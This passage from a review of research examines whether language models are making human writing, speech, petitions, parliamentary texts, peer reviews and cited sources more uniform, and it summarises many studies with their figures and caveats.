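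A fall in variance also doesn't reveal whether people changed. Suppose a share s of the texts on a website comes from models. If human texts have variance V₁, model texts have variance V₂, and their averages differ by D, then

overall variance = (1 − s)V₁ + sV₂ + s(1 − s)D²

Let V₁ be 1, V₂ be 0.5 and D be 1. With no model texts, the overall variance is 1. If models write 10% of the texts, it rises to 1.04, because the model texts differ from the human ones. If they write 60%, it falls to 0.94. The variance among the human texts stays the same throughout, so a website can become more uniform even if its human writers don't change. It can also become slightly more varied as models add uniform text.

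Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, dispute that scientific writing has become more uniform. They analyzed the full text of 14,262 papers from 44 years of CHI, the largest conference on how people interact with computers. Average word length barely changed from 1982 to 2020, then started rising in 2021 or 2022, before the first papers that ChatGPT could have influenced appeared in 2024. It then rose much faster, and most measures changed more between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026 than over any earlier period of the same length. Kosch and colleagues conclude that language models sped up a change that had already begun.

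The conference also dropped its page limits in 2021, and the number of papers has more than doubled since. Longer papers did not have longer words, so paper length does not explain the change. The growth in the number of papers might explain it, because new authors may write differently from established ones.

Kosch and colleagues report an 18.9% rise in a measure of vocabulary variety between the two periods as evidence against uniformity. But the measure covers how varied the words are within each paper, so it can rise even as papers become more alike, for example if every author adopts the same rich vocabulary. Something similar seems to have happened in the data from Sourati and colleagues, where the average of the complexity measures rose while the variance between texts fell. The two studies therefore contradict each other less than Kosch and colleagues suggest.

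The CHI study includes one measure of similarity between papers, the share of four-word phrases that appear in at least two papers out of a sample of 25. This share stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. The increase was small, began before ChatGPT was released, and disappeared when chatbot use was presumably at its highest. This measure therefore shows little sign of lasting convergence.

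Words that strengthen a claim became 16% more common in CHI papers, and they also became more common in engineering abstracts. Words that soften a claim became rarer in the engineering abstracts but hardly changed in frequency in the CHI papers. More emphatic writing therefore looks like the more general trend, and the loss of caution may be limited to certain fields or to abstracts.

### Unscripted speech

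The words in unscripted speech are most likely the speaker's own. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, began with 360,445 academic talks on YouTube and found that words ChatGPT favors had become more common. But speakers often read such talks from a script, which a model may have helped write. The researchers therefore turned to podcasts, keeping only episodes in which at least two people took turns speaking and which a classifier judged unscripted. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours. The classifier was right about 90% of the time, so some scripted episodes probably remain.

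One estimate of how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT combines other words that ChatGPT neither favors nor avoids, weighted so that the combination rose and fell in step with "delve" before ChatGPT's release. Any gap afterward is a sign of ChatGPT's influence, provided that nothing else affected "delve" differently from the comparison words. In podcasts about science and technology, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this baseline 13 to 18 months after the release. It was 31% to 32% above in business and education podcasts, although the result for education could be chance. It was only 9% above in a broad sample of podcasts and slightly below in sports podcasts.

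"Delve" is the most famous example. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common relative to their baselines, 13 of them clearly, and eight became less common, two of them clearly.

To check whether these words were already on the rise, the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates. On average, the most favored words showed no acceleration after those dates. The evidence that the trend changed at ChatGPT's release is therefore stronger here than for news or CHI papers, where some of the changes began earlier.

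Anderson and colleagues compared podcast episodes from before and after 2022, using 22.1 million words from 17 popular podcasts, mostly about science and technology. They took equal numbers from each podcast so that a different mix of shows could not explain the result. Of 34 words associated with AI, 20 occurred in the recordings. Together, these 20 words became about 23% more common, while synonyms such as "explore" and "investigate" rose by about 3%, which could easily be chance.

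The results for individual words are weaker. Fourteen of the 20 became more common, but only five of those increases were statistically significant. One was "align", which people may have said more often because they were discussing how to align AI systems with human values. "Crucial" and "realm", two well-known chatbot words, became significantly less common. Although the numbers of episodes were equal, Lex Fridman's podcast, on which AI researchers are frequent guests, supplied about 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one. Because there are only two periods, the comparison cannot show whether the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT.

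The two studies agree quite closely on "delve". Its use rose 47% in the smaller study, although that increase was not significant on its own. Such percentages can make the change sound bigger than it is. In the smaller study, "delve" went from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words. At 150 words a minute, that is one extra "delve" in about 80 hours of conversation, which few listeners would notice.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment to see whether people pick up a chatbot's words. They had 496 people play a game in which a chatbot described pictures, using one of two randomly assigned synonyms for certain things, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and the other synonym in 23%. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

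The random assignment makes this good evidence that people copy a chatbot's words without realizing it, at least for a few minutes. People also copy the words of human partners to a similar extent, so the effect may not be unique to machines. But millions of people talk to the same model, and if each picks up a little of its vocabulary, the same words can spread much further than they would from any one person.

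### Words that people now avoid

Some of the best-known chatbot words have since become less common. Researchers drew attention to "delve" and "intricate" in March and April 2024. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that both words then started to decline in arXiv abstracts, while less notorious chatbot words such as "significant" and "additionally" continued to rise. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) describes a similar split in four collections of abstracts. "Delve" rose sharply and then fell, and many adjectives also peaked and declined, but the use of "across" and "while" accelerated in all four collections.

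In CHI papers, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore", which models also favor, rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23 over the same years.

Writers may have started to avoid these words, or newer models may have stopped producing them. Kosch and colleagues favor the second explanation, because authors avoiding AI words would presumably have dropped all of them. This argument isn't very strong, because people can only avoid words they know are seen as signs of AI, and "delve" has had much more publicity than "underscore".

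The timing suggests that writers began avoiding "delve" before GPT models began using it less. In tests by Yakura and colleagues, "delve" was at or near the top of the list of words that GPT models added when editing text, and this tendency weakened markedly only with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The word's decline on arXiv had started more than a year earlier. By the time researchers were writing their papers for CHI 2026, both changes could have affected how often the word appeared.

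Speakers seem to avoid "delve" too. Its use in podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below the level expected without ChatGPT. In the last six months of data (to April 2026), it was 15% below that level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the broad sample. This suggests that people now associate the word with AI and avoid it, since its use should have only returned to normal if they had merely stopped hearing it from chatbots. However, some may be imitating newer models that use it less than people do.

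The em dash is just as notorious, and some people on social media say they have given it up. Yet *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* reports that its use accelerated in all four collections of abstracts. At CHI, dashes used as punctuation rose from 1.21 to 2.08 per 1,000 words between 2025 and 2026, the highest level in the conference's history. The increase covers only one year, so it may not last.

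Dropping a few words would not by itself make writing more varied. At its peak in CHI papers, "delve" made up about one word in 16,000, so an author could delete every instance without changing the sentence patterns, tone or structure. While "delve" was returning to its old level, words in CHI papers kept getting longer and the papers became harder to read. The fall in shared phrases in 2026 is the only sign of returning variety, and it too comes from a single year.

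People who try harder to sound human may change more than a few words. In *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Mezeklieva (2026) tested this with a chain of editors. Each participant edited a news article to make it read more convincingly as human writing and less like the work of a simulated language model. The edited version then went to the next participant. The simulated model also adopted earlier participants' strategies, as a real model might if it were trained on what people had written, so participants had to find new ways to differ from it.

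By their own judgment, they managed to do so in every round. But the vocabulary of the articles became steadily less varied, while the complexity of the sentences showed no consistent change. Mezeklieva had expected that people setting themselves apart from a machine might instead invent new expressions, as groups often do to distinguish themselves from outsiders.

The chain itself may partly cause this, since a text edited by many people in turn can lose detail whatever the editors intend. The participants also had no way to agree on new expressions, as a real community might over time. The thesis measures variety within each article, so it doesn't show whether people who avoid AI style become more like one another.

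People who try not to sound like a chatbot could make human writing more uniform if they all avoid the same things. Suppose five in every hundred writers used "delve" in 2021 and only three do now, because the other two worry about being mistaken for a chatbot. Those two have given up a word that set them apart from the other 95, so the group is slightly more uniform than before ChatGPT.

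## AI writing in newspapers, petitions, legislatures and peer review

AI-written text now appears in places meant for debate, including opinion pages, petitions, parliaments, public consultations and scientific peer review. Most researchers who study these places have measured how much AI text there is. These measurements can't show whether the range of arguments has narrowed, because a model may have helped someone express a view they wouldn't otherwise have written down.

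### Newspapers and their opinion pages

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to check 186,507 online articles from the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% of them as partly or entirely AI-generated, and a little over half of those as entirely AI-generated. The flagged share was 9.3% at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones.

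Pangram flagged 4.56% of opinion pieces that summer at the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, compared with 0.71% of news articles. In most of these opinion pieces it flagged only some passages, and about 0.6% of all opinion pieces seemed to be AI-written throughout. Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker. False alarms are unlikely to explain the result, because the detector flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022.

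The papers' regular columnists hardly ever had a piece flagged. Most of the AI text came from occasional contributors, such as politicians, executives and scientists. Many of them probably used to have staff draft their articles, so a model may sometimes be replacing a speechwriter.

No study has measured whether opinion pages now contain a narrower range of arguments. Any narrowing is probably small, since about 95% of the pieces show no sign of AI. Guest contributors also usually know what they want to argue, whereas the models in the debate comparison had to choose a position.

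There is more evidence of harm to accuracy. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated and 100 it had labeled human. They found made-up or incorrect claims in 41 of the articles labeled AI-generated and five of those labeled human. The AI articles may have come from papers with fewer editors, which could account for some of this gap. Articles rarely disclose that the author used AI, so readers usually can't tell which ones to be wary of. In another sample, only seven of 200 flagged articles disclosed it.

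AI text appeared in 8% of articles in English and 31% of articles in other languages. Most of these articles in other languages were in Spanish. Russell and colleagues suggest that local bilingual papers rely more on translation and other automation. If so, some small papers may be using AI to publish news in their readers' own language that they could not otherwise afford to produce, but the study did not test this.

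### A natural experiment with petitions

Petitions provide better evidence about effects, because one website gave its users an AI tool in some countries before others. In 2023, Change.org introduced a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. People in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access to it eleven weeks before people in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used this delay to estimate the tool's effect:

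effect = (change in the three countries) − (change in Australia)

The subtraction removes anything that affected all four countries equally, such as people using ChatGPT on their own. It works only if petitions in the four countries would otherwise have changed in parallel, as they had before the tool arrived.

The researchers estimate that the tool wrote over half the petitions in the countries that had it. The median petition, previously about 110 words long, grew by 54 words, and its language became more complex. The most common verbs in titles had been plain ones such as "stop" and "let", but "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent.

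Petitions also became more alike. The average cosine similarity between two petitions from the same country and week rose by 0.056, from 0.240. That average includes many petitions that people wrote themselves. If half the petitions were written with the tool, only a quarter of all pairs would consist of two such petitions. If those pairs accounted for the whole increase, their similarity would have risen by about 0.22, nearly doubling.

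This is probably the best evidence that an AI tool has made writing more uniform outside an experiment. It is weaker evidence about arguments, because the researchers did not count the causes people took up or the reasons they gave. Some of the increase may have occurred because the petitions were longer. But embeddings mostly capture meaning, and the titles also became less specific, so petitions may have lost some of the details that set them apart.

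Independent raters judged petitions better written and more persuasive when their writers had access to the tool, but these petitions attracted no more support. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points (margin of error −6.4 to +1.3). Corpus and colleagues suggest that the petitions may have improved only on the surface, that readers may have suspected AI, or that people may have felt less attached to a petition they hadn't written and so shared it less.

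Among people who wrote two petitions and had the tool only for the second, the share of petitions receiving a comment fell from 40.5% for the first to 35.7% for the second. This is weak evidence that the tool did harm, because second petitions also tended to do worse among people who had the tool both times or neither time.

There is little sign that the tool helped people who find writing difficult. The number of people starting petitions did not clearly change. Among people whose first petition had received no comments, those with the tool did no better with their second than those without it.

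### Parliaments and government documents

The Reuters Institute reported that members of parliament and journalists in the UK have noticed more speeches that begin "I rise to speak", and some of them blame ChatGPT. A single phrase is weak evidence of AI use, since politicians also copy one another.

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) examined 4,209 written statements to the UK Parliament, which normally come from ministers, and 13,565 motions by members of the Swedish parliament. They had Gemini and GPT-5 mini write new versions of older texts from short summaries, then trained a classifier to distinguish the older texts from the AI versions. The classifier adds up a weight for each word and pair of words, so anyone can check why it flagged a text.

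| Texts flagged | UK 2021, Sweden 2021–22 | UK 2025, Sweden 2024–25 | UK 2026, Sweden 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK statements, judged as a whole | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| UK statements, at least one paragraph | 2.4% | 8.1% | 15.5% |
| Swedish motions, judged as a whole | 0.03% | 4.7% | 6.5% |
| Swedish motions, at least one paragraph | 1.0% | 8.0% | 9.4% |

The first column covers a period before ChatGPT existed, so its figures are false alarms. The later increases are too large to dismiss, although the false alarm rate may have risen as new subjects came up or as politicians picked up words from chatbots. The UK figures for 2026 cover only four months. If ministers issued statements at their usual rate, 2.1% is about half a dozen documents.

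Government agencies also use AI models to write. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran about 3,000 documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources through the AI-text detector Pangram, whose maker helped fund the study. By 2026, Pangram flagged an average of 5% of the text in the American documents and 7% in the Chinese ones as AI-written, up from almost none in 2021. It flagged no text in a sample of documents about AI from the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules.

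Neither study measured the range of arguments. In parliaments, parties and ministers often settle their position before anyone starts drafting, so a model may affect the reasons they give more than the side they take.

### Public comments on regulations

Before a US agency adopts a rule, it usually has to publish a draft, invite comments from anyone and respond to the significant ones. Models could easily produce such comments in huge numbers. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that people often use AI and automation to generate comments on energy projects and environmental rules, raising concerns that these comments misrepresent public opinion.

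The one count available is small and found little AI text. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, a post that Claude wrote from a researcher's prompts, reports on 144 comments about telephone networks and satellites. Pangram classified 131 as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. But most came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organizations, and the results for mass campaigns on controversial rules could be very different.

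Those campaigns were already uniform before chatbots. A 2017 proceeding on internet regulation drew about 25 million comments, many of them copies of template letters. A campaign that used a model to write a different letter for each supporter would vary the wording without adding any arguments, and an agency would find it harder to recognize the letters as one campaign.

Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, examined what models say when they comment on their own. They asked five models how proposed rules should change in 558 real proceedings, then used another model to compare the answers with comments people had submitted. Without extra instructions, only 18% to 30% of a model's points matched one that a person had made. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how often one person's points match another's, but the kinds of points also differed:

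| Share of points | GPT-5-mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Drew on experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Recommended modifying the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Opposed the proposal | 5.1% | 30.4% |

When a model and a person addressed the same point, most models agreed with labor unions less often than with any other group. About three-quarters of the unions' points concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models'. Telling a model to write as a union changed its stance but did little to make it raise the points unions raised.

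These comments show what an agency might receive if people submitted a model's first draft. Someone who describes an accident at work and asks for help writing about it would probably get a more specific comment. Spangher and colleagues did not measure how much AI text the real comments contain, so their results don't show that consultations have already become narrower.

Such help could bring more people into the process. Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose voice counts?*, point out that well-resourced groups with specialized knowledge have long dominated consultations, and that models could help ordinary people understand and respond to a proposed rule. However, the groups that already take part may also be better at using the models. In the Reuters Institute article, the media-literacy expert Alex Mahadevan sees a similar benefit for non-native speakers who need to write research papers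 in English. The benefit seems likely, but none of the studies of these forums measured whether people writing in a second language were listened to more.

### Scores and criteria in peer review

Much of the evidence about AI use in peer review comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes its reviews. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimated that models had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025), who works for Pangram's maker, estimated that about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were AI-generated.

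Abdulhai and colleagues used these labels to select about 9,000 papers that each had one fully human and one fully AI-generated review. They then used GPT-4o to label the strengths and weaknesses mentioned in each review. Human reviewers were 58% more likely than the AI to criticize a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to comment on its relevance. The AI reviews were 136% more likely to discuss reproducibility and 84% more likely to discuss whether a method would work at a larger scale.

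The study's abstract says that the AI reviews gave scores "a full point higher", but the averages it reports, 4.43 and 4.13, differ by only 0.30. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) gives almost the same averages from Pangram's own analysis.

Both groups of reviews covered the same papers, so the difference in scores can't come from the choice of papers, but it could come from the choice of reviewers. Someone who has a model write a review may be busier, less expert or more lenient than other reviewers, and might have given a higher score anyway. ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Abdulhai and colleagues wrongly describe this policy as a ban on AI-generated reviews, and argue that it gave reviewers good reason to be careful.

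Models give lenient scores even when no human reviewer is involved. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reports that fully generated reviews nearly always gave scores between 6 and 7, even to weak papers. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review 60 ICLR papers. GPT gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, while people gave 4.3. If reviewers had copied such scores, the gap at ICLR would have been two or three points. Most of them probably chose the score themselves or asked the model to be tougher, so their own leniency could still account for some of the 0.30-point gap.

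A randomized trial at another AI conference, ICML 2026, avoids this problem. The organizers assigned papers and reviewers either to a policy that banned language models or to one that allowed limited use. According to the summary in *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026), allowing models made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer but hardly changed scores or decisions. This is good evidence that limited help does not inflate scores much, but weaker evidence about reviews that a model writes entirely.

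Small differences in scores can matter for borderline papers. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) compared pairs of similar ICLR papers in which only one had received an AI-assisted review. The paper with the AI-assisted review was 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, or 4.9 points if it was borderline. However, the papers in each pair may have differed in ways the researchers could not observe. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a larger analysis, found that AI-associated reviews were more lenient toward weaker papers. Meta-reviews, which sum up the reviews for the final decision, were also more likely to recommend acceptance at the same scores when AI seemed to have helped write them.

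### Whether reviewers find different problems

An editor asks several people to review a paper partly because each may notice something the others miss. Peer review is also the one setting here in which someone has directly measured whether people's arguments overlap more as AI use grows. Gusev had a language model list the problems that each review raised and identify which were the same, then calculated the overlap between each pair of reviews of a paper:

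overlap = shared problems / problems in the review that raised fewer

If one review raises five problems, another raises eight, and they have two in common, the overlap is 2/5, or 40%.

| ICLR reviews | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems per review | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Problems shared by two reviews | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| Average overlap | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Different problems raised by three reviews | 19.9 | 19.0 |
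| New problems added by the third review | 6.12 | 5.46 |

Overlap between reviewers rose sharply, but the practical loss so far is modest. Three reviewers together raised about one fewer problem than the year before. Some overlap is useful, because an editor can be more confident about a flaw that two reviewers noticed independently.

Several results link the change to AI. In 2026 and 2027, two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. In journals, the gap was 5.4 points. Because a model matched the problems raised in the reviews, a shared writing style could have increased the measured overlap. To test this, Gusev had a model rewrite pairs of older human reviews while keeping their content, which raised the overlap by less than one percentage point.

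The overlap is unlikely to arise just because the detector picks out reviewers who tend to make common criticisms. Gusev tested this by applying the detector to ICLR reviews from 2020 to 2023 and treating the highest-scoring 45% as if they were AI-written. These reviews overlapped no more than the others, apart from a negligible difference in 2023. Haste could still contribute to the overlap, because hurried reviewers may now be both more likely to use a model and more likely to settle for obvious criticisms.

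Flagged reviews don't account for the whole increase, because the overlap between two unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have used AI to find problems and then written the review themselves, which a detector would miss. The papers or the review process may also have changed.

Models may lead reviewers to the same problems by pointing them to the same parts of a paper. Gusev cites a study by Ghosh and colleagues (2026) in which AI reviewers drew more than half of their criticisms from the appendix. In a sample of actual ICLR reviews, the share of such criticisms rose from 11.3% to 27.6% between 2026 and 2027. Baumann and colleagues found that their agents also asked the same questions about very different papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews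 appeared in reviews of fewer than 1% of papers.

A single AI review may still be useful alongside human ones. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes an earlier test in which GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' comments overlapped. The greater risk is that several reviewers of the same paper consult similar models. In a sample of papers that Gusev used to check the method, pairs of reviews with one flagged review overlapped 2.9 points more than unflagged pairs, and pairs with both reviews flagged overlapped 7.4 points more than unflagged pairs.

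## Which facts and sources models bring into an argument

Reviewers who consult similar models seem to overlap more in the problems they notice. People who get their information from chatbots could likewise end up arguing from the same facts, even if each writes in a personal style. The debate essays provide little evidence about this, because the models that wrote them could not search the web and often appealed to research without naming it. Other researchers have studied the claims models make about a topic, the web pages AI search systems cite, and the papers models suggest as references.

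### How many different claims a model makes

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, K-pop and the Berlin Wall. They sent every model 200 requests about each topic, using real users' wording. A Llama model then split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims.

Software grouped claims as having the same meaning if each implied the other. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall fell" would count as one claim. "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" would be a separate claim because the first two do not imply the month. Wright and colleagues measured the variety of claims using the effective number, the same measure Schaeffer and colleagues used for metaphors. A score of 1,000 means as much variety as 1,000 equally common claims.

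For comparison, the top 40 Google results for each topic scored an average of 3,110. Every model scored lower, and the highest, GPT-5, scored 2,621. The real gap is probably larger, because 40 pages contain only a small part of what the web has on a topic, while 200 answers contain much more of what a model would say about it.

This comparison sets one model against pages by many writers, so it does not show how much variety people would find by consulting several models.

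When Wright and colleagues gave the models extracts from the top 20 Google results, the average score rose from about 940 to about 1,600, still roughly half the score of the web pages. Topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained the most, and the extracts generally helped more where the search results were more varied. The researchers had searched from the United States, which may have limited what they found about other countries.

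The models' answers also leaned toward what English speakers have written. For eight countries, the researchers matched claims in the answers to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five of the countries, the answers contained a significantly wider range of claims from the English articles than from the local-language ones, and the reverse was true for none. The requests were in English, so someone who asked in Japanese or Russian might get a different mix.

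Newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. Smaller models also made more varied claims than larger ones, perhaps because large models memorize more and so repeat the same well-known facts. But the score doesn't measure accuracy, so a wrong date counts as a new claim. Small models presumably get more dates wrong, so some of their extra variety may come from errors.

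### How concentrated citations are

AI search systems summarize web pages and cite some of them. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) examined 366,087 citations in answers that three companies' systems gave to real users between March and May 2025. About 9% of the citations were to news outlets.

| Company | Different news outlets cited | Share of news citations to its top 20 outlets | Gini index |
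|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 707 | 67.3% | 0.83 |
| Google | 881 | 31.9% | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 1,430 | 28.5% | 0.77 |

OpenAI's systems relied especially heavily on a few outlets, with Reuters alone receiving 22.8% of their news citations.

The Gini index, which economists often use for incomes, measures how unequally the citations are spread. It is 0 if every outlet receives the same number and approaches 1 if a single outlet among many receives nearly all of them. The formula is

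G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2U²x̄)

where U is the number of outlets, xᵢ is the number of citations to outlet i, and x̄ is the average number per outlet.

Suppose a system cites four newspapers five times each. All the differences are zero, so G = 0. Now suppose it also cites four local papers once each. There are 8 outlets with an average of 3 citations, and 16 pairs of outlets that differ by 4. The formula counts each pair twice, so

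G = (2 × 16 × 4) / (2 × 8² × 3) = 128 / 384 = 0.33

The Gini index has risen even though the system now cites twice as many papers and the original four's share of citations has fallen from 100% to 83%. This helps explain why Perplexity has a higher Gini index than Google even though its top 20 outlets receive a smaller share of citations. Perplexity cites many more outlets than Google, a lot of them only once or twice. The top 20's share is therefore a better guide to whether a few outlets dominate.

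Few of the cited outlets were right-leaning. Yang classified outlets by whether Democrats or Republicans were more likely to share their links on Twitter. Left-leaning outlets received between 14.5% and 26.3% of each company's news citations, and right-leaning ones between 0.3% and 1.2%. Most of the rest went to outlets in the center. Earlier studies found a similar tilt in Google's ordinary results, so AI search may have inherited it. Most of the users' questions were about subjects like technology, sports and entertainment, so these figures may not hold for political arguments.

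For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 25 most popular websites received 23.8% of all citations, and the systems cited most of the others only once. A third of the citations to those 25 went to government websites and 15.2% to Wikipedia. Some concentration is desirable, since a health agency will probably answer a question about vaccines better than a random blog.

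A long list of websites can also make an answer's sources look more varied than they are. If similar models wrote several of the cited pages, those pages may well repeat the same claims. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the cited pages they could retrieve through Pangram, which classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. The true figures may be higher, because Pangram missed about 31% of articles in a test on websites that journalists and experts had identified as publishing AI text.

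### How AI search differs from ordinary search

Neither of these audits ran the same questions through an ordinary search engine, so they cannot show whether AI search is more concentrated than ordinary search. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of 11,500 queries across Google's ordinary search, the AI Overviews shown above those results, and the Gemini chatbot model. It measures the overlap between each pair of systems as the number of pages that both listed divided by the number that at least one listed. If two systems each list ten pages and have three in common, the overlap is 3/17, or about 0.18.

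That was the average overlap between AI Overviews and ordinary search. The average was 0.16 between Gemini and ordinary search and 0.11 between Gemini and AI Overviews, although a Gemini model also writes the overviews. Random variation between runs explains only part of the difference. When the researchers ran a sample of queries twice, the two runs overlapped by 0.78 for ordinary search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini.

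However, low overlap between search systems is not new. On a measure that gives more weight to the top results, Google's ordinary results overlapped less with Bing's (0.14) than with Google's own AI Overviews (0.23).

AI search also relied less on the most popular websites. The 1,000 most popular sites supplied 37.8% of the pages in ordinary results, 36.5% of those in AI Overviews and 27.9% of those Gemini cited. The difference was larger for the first page listed, which came from one of these sites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that AI search simply sends everyone to the same famous websites.

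More obscure sources don't necessarily bring in more ideas. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) found that 53% of the websites AI Overviews cited were missing from Google's top ten results for the same query, and 27% were missing from the top 100. The researchers then used a language model to list the main concepts that came up for each query and checked how many each system covered. Google's top ten results covered 78% on average, and the five AI systems covered between 71% and 78%.

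This comparison probably understates what ordinary search offers, because Kirsten and colleagues counted only the titles and short extracts on Google's results page. The full pages contained more concepts, though many had little to do with the query. Concepts are also much broader than the claims Wright and colleagues counted, so an AI answer could mention all the main aspects of a topic and still include fewer specific facts than the pages it summarizes.

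Ordinary search results also make disagreement easier to see. Kirsten and colleagues collected yes-or-no questions and labeled each response as yes, no or mixed. Google's top ten results all had the same label for only 16% of the questions. The AI systems gave a single answer to each question, which was mixed in 26% of cases and a yes or a no in the rest. When the researchers repeated a question five minutes later, the label of the AI answer changed in 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the system and its settings.

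*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on a source in Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits. The content a summary takes from its sources may therefore matter more than which sources it lists.

Huang and colleagues split AI answers into individual statements and had a language model estimate how well each cited page supported them. In Google's AI Overviews, social media and forum pages supported the answer 22 percentage points less than the average source for the same query. Such sites made up only 0.1% of the citations from a small GPT model with web search, compared with 13.4% of Google's ordinary results. Forums contain plenty of errors, but many people also describe their own experience there. Models seldom drew on such experience when they commented on proposed regulations.

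### Different systems cite different sources

AI search systems from different companies cite different mixes of news outlets. Yang scored how similar models' news citations were, with 1 meaning the same outlets in the same proportions. Pairs of models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, while pairs from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58. Someone who asks two companies' systems the same question may therefore see quite different journalism.

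Some of the differences follow commercial interests. According to *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), three Chinese systems strongly favor their owners' websites. Baidu's Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu's own sites, almost 14 times the study's baseline. The figures for ByteDance's Doubao were similar, and Tencent's Yuanbao gave 14.2% to Tencent's sites. Google's AI Overviews and Gemini cited YouTube, which Google owns, more often than ordinary Google search did.

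Publishers can also narrow the range of sources a chatbot cites by withholding their content to protect their business. Grossman and colleagues found 21 well-known publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and the New York Times, that appeared in both ordinary search results and AI Overviews but never in Gemini's citations. All of them had told Google not to use their content for Gemini.

Sources also differ by language. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compared the source websites for Baidu's answers in Chinese and Google's answers in Chinese and English. For answers in Chinese, Baidu and Google shared only 103 of 3,183 websites, an overlap of 0.032. The overlap between Google's Chinese and English answers was similar, at 0.034.

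### References that models suggest

In academic writing, the choice of sources affects which earlier work gets credit and which objections readers hear about. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, tested how models choose sources. They removed every sentence containing a citation from 1,746 papers on language processing from 2025. They then asked six models to write a replacement for each sentence and suggest as many real papers as the original had cited. The models received the paper's title, venue and year, the section heading, and the sentences before and after the gap. All the papers appeared after the models' training ended, so the models could not have memorized the original references.

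The models tended to suggest famous papers. Depending on the model, the suggested papers had up to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose for the same purpose. This tendency was strongest when the citation supported a claim. It was much weaker when the citation expressed disagreement or a contrast, and in those cases two of the models suggested papers with fewer citations than the ones people chose.

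For contrasts, the models instead chose work that was older by 1.6 to 3.3 years on average. Some of this difference is expected, because a model cannot suggest a paper that appeared after its training. But the pattern remained when Liu and colleagues considered only references old enough for the models to know.

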